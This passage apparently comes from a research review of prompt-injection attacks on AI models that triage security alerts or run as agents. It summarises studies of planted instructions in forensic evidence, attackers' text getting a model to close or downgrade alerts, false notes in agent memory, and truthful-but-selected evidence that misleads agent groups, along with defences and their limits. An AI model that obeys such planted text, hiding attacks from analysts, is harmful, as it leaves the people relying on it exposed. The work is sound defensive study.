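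In Canale's complete system, the riskiest alerts went to analysts without passing through the model, and the attacker failed to hide any of the seven attacks it targeted. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two of the seven, but each of those attacks had also raised another alert that the attacker's text could not reach. This is the strongest direct support for relying on records outside the attacker's control, but it is very little evidence. An attacker who normally succeeded three times in ten would still fail seven times in a row about 8 percent of the time. The extra alerts also create more work, since the system opened 4.3 case files for each attack it detected. In three new simulations, the model removed four attacks from the analysts' view.

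In *StateFence*, Dai and Guerra-Manzanares (2026) tested a fixed rule that can overrule a model's rating of an alert. For instance, the rule sets the rating to critical if the evidence contains signs of a misused administrator account. Four fairly recent models, including Claude Opus 4.5, each received 64 cases with disguised instructions planted in the evidence. The planted text turned a correct rating into a wrong one in 19 to 25 percent of cases without a defence, and in 2 to 6 percent with the rule and some filtering. The rule looks for words chosen for these scenarios, so it may not suit other attacks, and anyone who can put those words into the evidence could set off false alarms.

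*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) shows the sharpest contrast between judging a text by its wording and checking what it claims. The attacker planted false notes in an agent's memory, such as a claim that the agent had already processed a certain source. A filter that looked for suspicious wording gave no protection once the attacker adapted to it, and at least 98 percent of the attempts on two GPT-4o models succeeded. Checking the notes against a record of what the agent had executed stopped all 300 attempts on each model, but this works only as long as the attacker can't also write to that record. The study concerns an agent's memory rather than a break-in, but the notes were false claims in ordinary English, much like a false line in a command history.

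A model given better evidence may not rely on it. In the demonstration from *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, letting models examine the mislabelled pictures directly defeated the planted text for only one of the two models tested.

These checks also miss evidence that is true but misleading. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) studied groups of agents that read the same selected facts and drew a false connection between those facts. The agents accepted the resulting rumours more than half the time, both under majority voting and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions. In the company's case, the checks would also miss a theft that the employee had staged to look like an outsider's.
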